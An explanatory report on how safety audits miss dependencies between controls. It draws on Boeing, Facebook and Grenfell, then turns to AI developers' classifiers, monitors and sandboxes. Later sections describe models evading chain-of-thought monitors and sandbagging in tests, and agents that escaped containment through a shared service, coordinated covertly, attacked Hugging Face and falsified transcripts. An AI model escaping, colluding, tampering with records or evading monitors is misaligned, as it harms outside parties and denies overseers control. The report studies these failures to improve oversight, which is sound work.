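In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, including how the system can fail. The act also required the FAA to re-examine how it certifies changed aircraft. In August 2024 the FAA revised its rules on system safety assessments to make them more consistent and comprehensive. A working group had recommended that revision in 2001, and JATR had later urged the FAA to hurry with it.

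The aircraft itself also had to change. In the conclusion of its review, FAA (2021) lists the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor and the repeated commands from MCAS as the first two safety issues. The redesigned software compares both sensors and no longer pushes the nose down again each time the pilots correct it.

### Facebook's description of its privacy controls

In 2011, Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, and agreed to outside audits of its privacy practices every two years. The FTC had accused the company of deceiving users about how much of their information it would keep from third-party apps, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018). Third-party apps were therefore a known source of harm before the audits began.

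The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) assessed Facebook's privacy program for February 2015 to February 2017 and found the privacy controls effective. The public first saw PwC's *Independent Assessor's Report on Facebook's Privacy Program* (2018) with heavy redactions. PwC tested controls against a description that came largely from Facebook.

Facebook's influence began with the criteria. In the terms of a SOC 2 report, it supplied both the claim and much of the benchmark. Facebook (2013) told the FTC that it had developed its own assertions and controls, using an accountants' framework of privacy principles as a guide. Facebook (2015), a letter to the FTC about the previous assessment, described a programme of nine assertions supported by 61 controls. For 2015 to 2017, PwC examined management's assertion that the programme met these company-specific criteria, and took no responsibility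 for whether Facebook was complying with the law.

Management's decisions also affected which businesses the assessment covered. When Facebook bought a company, it decided whether to integrate it or let it operate independently. In a letter released with Facebook's letter, PwC explained that it had left independently operated affiliates out of the 2013–2015 assessment because the order required a privacy programme for Facebook itself. PwC still tested Facebook's privacy controls where those businesses used them. Readers therefore needed to know how each business was connected to Facebook to judge how much the assessment left out.

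The FTC noticed this problem and wrote to Facebook in June 2015 and June 2017 to ask how the assessments had dealt with acquired companies. For the second period, Facebook confirmed that PwC had tested both the privacy controls that acquired companies used and Facebook's process for assessing the impact of acquisitions. These questions about the limits of the scope were sensible, but the scandal that followed came from an outside app, not a company Facebook had bought.

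### Data that left through an app

In 2014, an app called thisisyourdigitallife collected information about millions of Facebook users, and its developer sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, a data-mining firm. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) reports that Facebook allowed apps to collect such data at the time but changed its rules later that year. The sale broke Facebook's terms, and Facebook learned of it in late 2015, in the middle of the period that PwC later found satisfactory.

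The harm arose because Facebook both gave an app broad access to data and relied on the developer to follow its terms after the data had left Facebook. The developer's compliance was in effect a complementary control, since Facebook's protection of the data depended on it. An auditor could have confirmed that Facebook had terms for developers and gave the app only the access its rules allowed, without learning whether the developer was selling the data.

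The app collected the data between February 2013 and February 2015, a period PwC assessed, so the timing helps defend only PwC's next assessment, which covered 2015–2017. An auditor who compared the app's access with Facebook's rules might still have found nothing wrong, because the rules permitted that access. The auditor would have needed broader criteria, such as whether users' data stayed protected after Facebook shared it.

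Facebook discovered the sale in 2015. Even within the same scope, an auditor should have wanted to know about it, because a known misuse of user data was evidence that the controls over developers might not work. According to the Los Angeles Times, the published report doesn't make clear whether Facebook told PwC. If it didn't, the cause was partly concealment, and if it did, PwC may have done too little with the information. More than half of the report's 54 pages were fully redacted, so the public couldn't tell how thoroughly PwC had tested the controls over apps.

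A wider scope that followed the data to outside developers might have uncovered the sale. It would probably at least have shown how little Facebook could verify once a developer had the data. It would not have helped with the other uncertainty unless Facebook also had to report known incidents to the auditor.

PwC declined to comment when the report became public, according to AP's *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018). Facebook replied that it remained strongly committed to protecting people's information. It had made a fuller, legal defence in a 2015 letter, which said that the order limited the required assessment to the practices of Facebook, Inc. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* describes the company using a close reading of the order to defend other data sharing. The New York Times had reported that device makers could retrieve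 information about users' friends, including friends who believed they had barred such sharing.

### What the 2019 order asked of assessors

In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook and secured a new order. The order requires the assessor to collect and test evidence itself, and bars it from basing its findings mainly on what Facebook's managers claim (FTC, 2019). Managers can still describe their controls, but the assessor needs independent evidence that the description is right.

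Several other provisions deal with weaknesses in the earlier arrangement:

- Facebook may not misrepresent anything to the assessor, and must hand over all relevant privacy information.
- Facebook must send incident reports to both the assessor and the FTC. Under this rule, the assessor should not have to discover a case like Cambridge Analytica from the newspapers.
- The privacy programme must include closer oversight of outside developers, and must extend to services such as WhatsApp and Instagram that share Facebook's data.
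- Only the FTC and an independent privacy committee can approve or remove the assessor, who reports directly to the FTC.

The first two provisions respond to concealment, and the third widens the programme that the assessor examines. The FTC says the assessor must now "look under the hood".

The consulting firm Protiviti made the first assessment under the new order and did not rely primarily on management's assertions (Protiviti, 2021). Swift (2021), in *Facebook’s comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*, reported that the firm found significant gaps and weaknesses, even though Facebook had invested substantially in compliance. The stricter rules may have exposed problems that PwC had missed, but the two results are not directly comparable because Protiviti was also examining a larger programme in its first six months.

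### Certified panels at Grenfell Tower

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people in June 2017. Contractors had recently refurbished the building, covering it with insulation and an outer layer of cladding panels. The panels, called Reynobond 55 PE, had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. According to The Independent, a public inquiry found in 2019 that the cladding was the main reason the flames climbed the building so fast.

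The cladding panels on Grenfell Tower had a certificate, issued in January 2008, from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a leading certifier of construction products. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, the manufacturer, Arconic, sent a copy to the cladding contractor, Harley, in April 2014 to support the panels' use on the tower. Harley passed it on to the main contractor, Rydon, and the architects, Studio E.

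Arconic sold flat sheets, which another company, CEP, cut and folded into cassettes, box-like panels that could hang on the building. The certificate applied only to the fabricated panels, a narrower scope than a reader might have expected. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry saw no evidence of British or European fire tests on the flat sheets, or of any certificate for them.

The certificate also covered only one product in the wall that residents depended on. The wall contained panels, insulation, an air gap between them, barriers meant to stop fire spreading through the gap, and window surrounds. The BBA also certified Kooltherm K15, one of the insulation products on the tower. But certificates for the panels and the insulation could not show how the two would burn together, or whether the barriers would hold back a fire. The inquiry had found in 2019 that the insulation behind the panels contributed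 to the spread of the flames. To judge that contribution, an assessor would have needed to consider the assembled wall, for instance by building a large mock-up with every layer in place and lighting a fire at the bottom.

### Dishonesty within the scope of a certificate

Arconic's panels were themselves dangerous, and Arconic had evidence of it, so the narrow scope of a certificate that covered the panel and not the whole wall explains only part of the harm at Grenfell. Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* says the inquiry found that the company had relevant test data from early 2005, three years before the BBA issued the certificate. By the summer of 2011, Arconic knew that the panels performed much worse in a fire as cassettes than in another form. The Independent quotes the inquiry's finding that Arconic "deliberately concealed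 from the market the true extent of the danger" of the cassettes, particularly on tall buildings.

A competent certifier with all of Arconic's test results could have identified this danger without examining any other part of the wall. The BBA's best defence is therefore that Arconic hid the evidence. A certifier of products can also argue that a building's designer must check how the products work together. The defence based on concealment has some merit, but the inquiry did not accept that concealment excused the BBA. Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell’s deadly cladding* reports the inquiry's conclusion that the manufacturers' dishonest strategies succeeded "in a large measure due to the incompetence of the BBA".

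The second argument is weaker in practice because people used the certificates to decide what was safe to put on a building. Heath reported in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 28* that contractors and building control officers said they had trusted the products because of their BBA certificates. Nobody has assessed the wall if the certifier leaves it to the designer and the designer relies on the certifier.

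A fire test of the complete wall might have revealed the problem with the panels even if Arconic had kept its data secret, because the testers would have seen them burn. A wider scope can therefore make concealment harder, but a company can also manipulate a test of a whole system. Celotex, which made most of the insulation on the tower, passed a test of a complete wall in 2014 with the help of fire-resistant boards. It then left the boards out of its description of the test, so the result did not apply to the wall it described to customers.

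In December 2018, before the inquiry finished, the government banned most combustible materials from new work on the outer walls of blocks of flats over 18 metres tall in England. Builders can no longer justify combustible cladding on these blocks by showing that a complete wall passed a fire test. The ban applies to the parts, and makes their interaction less important by removing fuel. The Building Safety Act 2022 addresses the whole building by requiring a new regulator to approve the design of a tall residential building before construction starts, and the finished building before residents move in.

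## How do safety controls at AI developers depend on one another?

Larkfield's auditor examined the classifier and the monitor, but both rely on controls and people outside the audit. The model's training affects how much the monitor can detect, and the staff who run the isolated test environment decide when to switch the classifier off. The table lists the main dependencies among the four controls.

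| Control | What it needs from elsewhere | How it could fail without a fault of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Training tasks that reward acceptable behaviour | Larkfield rewards the model for completing a task by getting round a restriction |
| Classifier | All customer traffic, and gaps that differ from the model's | The team that trains both forgets the same subject |
| Monitor | A complete log, a model that writes down its plans, and staff who act on alarms | A new model leaves its plans out of its written reasoning |
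| Isolated test environment | Shared services and contractors' networks that offer no way out | An agent reaches the internet through a service that other systems also use |

Ordinary testing adds another dependency. To find the limits of a new model's abilities, staff test it with the classifier switched off, because the classifier would hide some of those abilities. During these tests, the test environment has to contain the model without the classifier's help.

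Much of the evidence about real developers comes from OpenAI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company relies on three reinforcing safeguards. Alignment, which means training a model to act as its developer intends, makes harmful actions less likely. Monitoring detects harmful actions, and security limits what a model can reach. The three reinforce one another when all of them work, but a failure in one can weaken the others.

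### Safety methods with the same weaknesses

Larkfield's monitor is an AI model, and a cheap way to build one is to adapt a copy of the model it will watch. If the original doesn't recognise a certain series of actions as an attack, the copy may not either. Larkfield could use another company's model instead, but this would help less if that company had trained its model on similar text by similar methods.

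Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how far different ways of making AI models safe would fail in the same conditions. They compared seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another AI's ratings.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.
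- In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and answers questions without pursuing goals.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task among weaker AIs and uses the results to train a stronger one.

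Dung and Mai then listed seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. For each of the 49 pairs of technique and failure mode, they judged whether the failure mode could defeat the technique, relying on existing research rather than experiments of their own.

| Failure mode | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
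| Developers won't or can't pay the technique's extra cost | Scientist AI, amplification | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with one another | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
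| Training on one narrow bad task causes bad behaviour in general | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models apply their safety training dangerously in new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest techniques to adopt, but they share five of the seven failure modes. Dung and Mai attribute this to their common training process. A developer that used all three would have less protection than the number of techniques suggests. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, dangerous behaviour in new situations, so they complement each other much better. But nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general model.

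Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that current techniques share many failure modes and that relying only on these techniques carries high risk. They call the analysis exploratory, and some entries in their table are debatable. For example, they write that AIs trained by amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but they mark the technique as free of both problems in the table.

The table also contains no failure rates. Two techniques may share a failure mode and still fail on different occasions, so the table gives reason to doubt independence but can't supply a value for beta, the share of failures with a common cause. Dung and Mai left monitoring out of the comparison, although they think it promising as an extra layer because it works so differently. By that reasoning, Larkfield's monitor may add more to its refusal training than a second kind of feedback would. Larkfield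 loses part of this advantage if it builds the monitor from the same model that the monitor checks.

### A monitor that depends on training

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can check these steps for plans to cheat or break a rule. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this can work far better than watching only a model's actions and outputs. But the monitor can detect a plan in the reasoning only if the model writes it down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

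Training can make a model harder to monitor. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and an automated grader scores each attempt. Suppose Larkfield's grader also reads the model's reasoning and deducts points whenever the model writes that it will copy the answer from a hidden file. The model can avoid the deduction by no longer copying, or by copying without mentioning it. If it learns to copy without mentioning it, it still cheats, and the monitor loses its best evidence of the cheating. OpenAI's training guidelines, published in September 2026, recommend that automated graders not see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

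Safety controls also depend on the model's design. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, uses a method called recurrent depth, so part of its reasoning is not in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that the first news report on the design had caused undue alarm, and said that the company had limited its use.

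In its documentation for Astra, OpenAI acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, as The Stack reported. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid secret reasoning inside ordinary text. It stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors.

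Forkast scores Astra at 60.9 per cent for controlling its own reasoning, against 16.1 per cent for the previous model, Sol. Before Astra, OpenAI published research concluding that this kind of control was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time. That may have been right about the models OpenAI had then, but it was a poor guide to Astra.

OpenAI argues in its defence that Astra also behaves better. The company treats alignment as its main protection and monitoring as an additional one. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

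This evidence is harder to interpret because the two protections are connected. If each model misbehaved 100 times and the flagging system detected 80 cases by Sol but only 40 by Astra, Astra would receive half as many flags without behaving any better. Weaker detection probably doesn't explain the whole fall in flags, since OpenAI also reports better results for Astra on separate alignment tests. But the fall is good evidence of better behaviour only if the chance of detecting bad behaviour has stayed about the same.

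An audit of the monitor that excluded training would miss the monitor's dependence on training. Suppose Larkfield's monitor catches 90 of 100 planted violations in July. In September the training team lets a grader read the model's reasoning, and in October the monitor catches only 55 of 100. The monitor's code, settings and list of authorised users have not changed, and it would still catch 90 if the auditor reran it on July's recordings. To find the problem, the auditor would have to test the monitor on the new model, and to explain it, they would have to look at the training.

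At least one planned assessment covers both training and monitoring. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an agreement between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo is to assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert safeguards, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

### Contractors and outside software

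Developers also depend on controls that other companies run. Meta and Google each reported in 2026 that a model had entered other companies' systems during tests run with Irregular, an outside contractor. For an auditor, a testing contractor is much like Microsoft Azure in the ANS report.

Suppose Larkfield asks a contractor to test a new model's hacking skills on an imitation corporate network. The contractor builds the network and is supposed to keep it off the internet. If the contractor leaves a connection open, the model can reach real companies. Larkfield's own test environment doesn't prevent this, even if it works exactly as specified, because the model isn't running inside it.

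Readers would at least learn about the contractor from a SOC 2 carve-out, but they wouldn't learn from the exclusion statement in Larkfield's report that a contractor is involved or that part of the testing happens elsewhere. ANS's customers can also read its report and choose another supplier, whereas the companies that a test model breaks into may have no relationship with the developer.

Outside software can create the same dependency inside a developer's own network. OpenAI's research agents installed software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted but another company, JFrog, had written. Much of the agents' isolation depended on this service, but because OpenAI hosted it, no boundary between organisations would have prompted an auditor to ask about it.

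### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Some of the agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack.

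OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes the safeguards around these agents. They include a counterpart to each of Larkfield's four controls, and each of these counterparts had a weakness that increased reliance on the others.

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests on its public products, so the test would measure the models' full abilities. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviews that customers' agents have. Running the test without these safeguards was reasonable as long as the test environment contained the agents.

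The agents got around their isolation from one another and from the internet through the same shared service, Artifactory. The test environment gave them no direct internet access but let them reach Artifactory. They used it as a message board and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

The models' training made them more likely to look for such weaknesses. OpenAI found that the research model had sometimes earned rewards during training for probing its surroundings, and that this behaviour became more common over one of the training runs. The test added to the problem because no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

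Monitoring was the remaining safeguard. OpenAI already had monitors that read chains of thought, but it had used them mainly on its employees' coding agents and not on research. Other security tools raised alarms. On 27 June, one alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of Artifactory. They fixed the weaknesses they had found, and tests of hacking ability resumed on 7 July. Agents found a new way out the next day and breached Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

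The failures may also have made one another worse. Agents had been misusing Artifactory since May, during training runs as well as tests. The research model was in training while the improvised message board and the unintended route to the internet existed. OpenAI thinks that rewards for improvised communication during training probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the model later. A gap in the test environment may therefore have helped train the model to be better at finding gaps. Separate audits of the environment and the training could easily miss this effect.

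METR and OpenAI give different impressions of how much the agents tampered with records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw. Both statements could be true if the agents falsified only some copies of a record. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own, and its investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's response. The account of the training and the missed alarms therefore comes only from OpenAI, although a company has little reason to invent such failures.

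An auditor could have correctly issued a clean opinion on OpenAI's public classifiers in June. OpenAI says the classifiers would have flagged this activity as unsafe, but they were switched off. Even an honest and competent auditor of those classifiers would have missed the danger because of the audit's limited scope. Scope does not explain the problem with the alarms, because staff had evidence of serious trouble before the attack and let the testing continue.

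OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls. It also warned that agents can combine weaknesses into attacks "that may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". According to Help Net Security, OpenAI has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services and added separate layers of network isolation.

### Auditing systems as well as models

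The dependencies continue after a developer releases a model, because customers combine it with other components to build products. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh use the term "cascade" for the way effects accumulate across these components.

In one invented example, a company provides a mental health chatbot for its staff. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, and a database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service reads the messages and wrongly classifies them as a mental health crisis. A third component then sends a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply. The company ends up with a formal report about an employee who was having a stressful day, even though the language model may have responded properly to what it received.

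Neumann and Singh reviewed research on auditing language models and found that it focuses on the two ends of this chain. Some audits test a model's abilities, or vary one component while leaving the others unchanged. Others test the finished product without examining its components. An audit of the product might show that the chatbot files too many reports, but not which combination of components causes this. An audit of the language model might find nothing wrong.

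Three features of AI products make the middle of the chain hard to examine. Components can change one another's effects, so an auditor can't always trace a result to one of them. Each company usually sees only the components it manages. The chain can also change while the product runs, particularly if an agent chooses its own tools. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to examine how components interact, in addition to testing models. They recommend methods that track data from one component to the next, and tests that vary the configuration of the whole system.

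For Larkfield, this would mean testing the model and the classifier as customers use them. A customer might add instructions that weaken the model's refusals, or a translation tool that rewrites requests before they reach the classifier, and Larkfield's own tests would include neither.

Neumann and Singh argue persuasively about what can go wrong, but their argument is mostly conceptual. They don't measure how often cascades cause harm, and they propose directions for research, not a finished audit method. An auditor who tests only the finished system may also get a result that is hard to explain or repeat. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that broadening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several agents, introduces many more sources of variation in the result. Tests of single components therefore remain useful for finding the cause of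 a result.

### How much do correlated layers help?

A second layer of protection still helps whenever it catches something the first missed, even if the two share many weaknesses. OpenAI argues for using several layers, which it calls defence in depth, so that it depends less on any one of them.

OpenAI has some evidence that its second layer, monitoring, helps when containment fails. In September 2026 a model in training got past a faulty network setting and reached the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company's expanded monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

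OpenAI also replayed its records of the July attack through the new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it expanded the system. The alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and in June and July they twice let testing continue after an alarm.

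A developer can't tell from one success and one replay how much the layers reduce the risk. To measure that, it would have to run every attempt against every layer, including attempts that an earlier layer had already stopped, and record the results. Suppose Larkfield stages 1,000 escape attempts. The test environment fails to contain 50 of them, and the monitor misses 100 of the 1,000. If the failures were independent, the monitor would miss a tenth of the 50 escapes, or 5. Suppose it instead misses 20. Both layers then fail in 2 per cent of attempts, which is four times the 0.5 per cent expected from independent failures but still well below the 5 per cent that would escape unnoticed without a monitor. The monitor has removed 60 per cent of the risk, compared with the 90 per cent expected from its overall miss rate.

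OpenAI already collects some data of this kind. The first layer of its monitoring is a quick screening tool. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company sends a random 5 per cent of the activity that passes this screening for further review. Its most advanced training runs and its employees' coding agents skip the first layer and go straight to the next. Suppose the screening flags 900 real problems, and reviewers find 3 more in the random sample. Since the sample is a twentieth of the activity that passed, the best estimate is that the screening missed 60 problems out of 960, or about 6 per cent. Because reviewers found only 3, the usual statistical margin is wide, and the screening could have missed anywhere from about 12 to 175 problems.

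The sample also reveals only the problems that the reviewers recognise. If they overlook half of those in the sample, the true number of misses is nearer 120. The data would not show this, because a problem that both layers miss looks the same as harmless activity. A developer can find such cases by planting problems and counting how many get past both layers. It would need to repeat this for each new model, because the monitor may miss far more of one model's misbehaviour than of another's.

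## What have outside assessments of AI developers covered and left out?

To test how a developer's controls work together, an assessor would need access to all of them and a contract that allowed questions about them all. Published assessments have usually been narrower. Many come from METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no compensation for its work. Companies do give it access to their models. METR states its conclusions as judgements about risk and doesn't use the two levels of assurance that accountants use.

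### Four assessments by METR

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and how well such a deployment could withstand security and monitoring. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

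In March 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR judged a claim made by Anthropic, much as an auditor judges management's assertion in a SOC 2 report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

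In September, METR (2026) summarised its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research and development (R&D), and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.

METR then gave a fuller answer to much the same question. From mid-August to late October, it analysed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's R&D. The resulting report, published on 5 November, covers only Anthropic and is separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

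| | Frontier Risk Report | Review on Opus 4.6 | Summary on Opus 5.5 | High-access assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Rogue deployments inside four companies | Anthropic's report on sabotage by one model | One model's effect on R&D, and AI's effect so far | AI's effect on Anthropic's R&D |
| Period | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Report versions of 11 February and 3 March 2026 | Tests over 10 business days before release | About 11 weeks, to late October 2026 |
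| Access | Internal models, raw chains of thought, non-public information | Unredacted report and other materials | Included the model itself, for five test tasks | Internal data and about 15 interviews |
| Left out | Indirect undermining of human control | Risks other than sabotage | Alignment, and compliance with Anthropic's thresholds | Particularly sensitive interview topics and some data |
| Company's control over the text | Could redact its own information, but not veto the report | Redacted its own report, which METR saw in full | Could review and edit METR's draft | Could redact METR's report |
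| Conclusion | Small rogue deployments plausible, highly robust ones not | Agrees with Anthropic, but criticises parts of its argument | Preliminary findings on two claims | About twice the earlier pace, possibly 1.3 to 3 times |

The Frontier Risk Report comes closest to assessing how parts work together. METR organised its evidence into means (what harm agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt it) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). A company with a weak monitor may still face little risk if its agents can't do much damage. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

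The reassuring part of this conclusion therefore depends on the agents' limited capabilities at the time. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust over the following months as capabilities advanced, so the conclusion could become false even if all four companies kept their March safeguards unchanged.

METR left "indirect undermining of human control" out of its report's scope, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made summary that links to METR's section headings. That category presumably includes agents that stay where they were deployed but skew the research they do for staff. A monitor that looks for agents running without permission might not detect them.

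### How developers cite narrow assessments

METR stated that in its work on Opus 5.5 it had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that its summary did not assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. Anthropic did not mention these limits in its announcement.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions that external evaluators, including METR, tested the model before release. The next sentence describes the model's results on Anthropic's own alignment tests, which were the best so far. Both sentences can be true, but a reader could easily conclude from them that METR had checked the model's alignment.

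Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the longer technical document for the same release, is more carefully worded. Anthropic writes there that its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, and that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". This doesn't contradict METR's statement about thresholds, because findings can be consistent with a claim without being a strong test of it.

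Suppose Larkfield says its monitor catches 90 per cent of violations, and an outsider plants ten violations, of which the monitor catches eight. That result is consistent with Larkfield's claim. It would occur 19 per cent of the time if the true rate were 90 per cent, but also 12 per cent of the time if the rate were 60 per cent. The result is therefore only 1.6 times as likely at the rate Larkfield claims as at 60 per cent.

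Companies can also describe an assessment as broader than it was and then correct themselves. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, published on 7 April 2026, included a passage on red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard. Three days later, Anthropic clarified that the testers had worked on one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. Anthropic deserves credit for listing the change openly, but anyone who read only the first version could have misunderstood what was tested. In its list of publications, METR refers to "a subset" of the company's monitoring and security systems when describing its own three-week exercise at Anthropic that spring.

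In October 2026 METR reported on a similar exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing a single control, OpenAI's internal monitoring system.

### Who controls the published text

The contract for an assessment determines what the assessor may examine and what the public may read. METR's agreements have varied a good deal, even with the same company within one year.

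METR (2026) conducted its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post before publication. Anthropic had a right to review and edit the Opus 5.5 summary, and METR signed off on the final text. METR had more freedom with the Frontier Risk Report because the four companies had no right to approve it. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to comments.

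But the companies had other forms of control. Each could silently leave the Frontier Risk Report at any point before approving its non-public information for publication, and METR wrote that it could do so for any reason. Readers know that four companies finished, but they can't tell from this whether another withdrew after seeing a bad result. An exclusion statement can't help them if the agreement also keeps the withdrawal secret.

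Under US rules on internal control, managers can't hide a material weakness by blocking the rest of the audit, but a company could have responded to a similar finding from METR by withdrawing from the report.

METR wrote that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and that its need for good working relationships with companies had influenced the design and smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices may have been a sensible concession for access, but they make the report less useful to someone who wants to judge one company.

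Redactions cause a different problem. For its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic gave METR all the text it planned to withhold from the public and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. This could give readers some reassurance, since an outsider had seen the missing passages. The high-access assessment of 2026 was different because the missing passages were in METR's own report.

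thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's account of what happened. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which they did.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would add to the risks that worried METR. He also said METR had complete independence to form its conclusions.

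Both points are reasonable, but an assessment can be independent without being transparent. If METR had misunderstood one of the redacted charts, a rival research group or a customer could not find the mistake. Anthropic's staff could, but they are the people METR was assessing.

### Separate reviews of one risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes ratings for four kinds of threat. Two had worsened since the previous report, though neither was above "low". The rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had gone from "very low" to "low", and the rating for known chemical and biological weapons had worsened after Anthropic disclosed a gap in a classifier that had lasted eleven months.

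METR reviewed two sections of the August report separately. Its review of the misalignment section appeared on 20 October, and its review of the automated R&D section on 5 November. Neither was a review of the section on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic had disclosed the classifier gap. METR's list of publications up to 5 November contains no review of the report as a whole.

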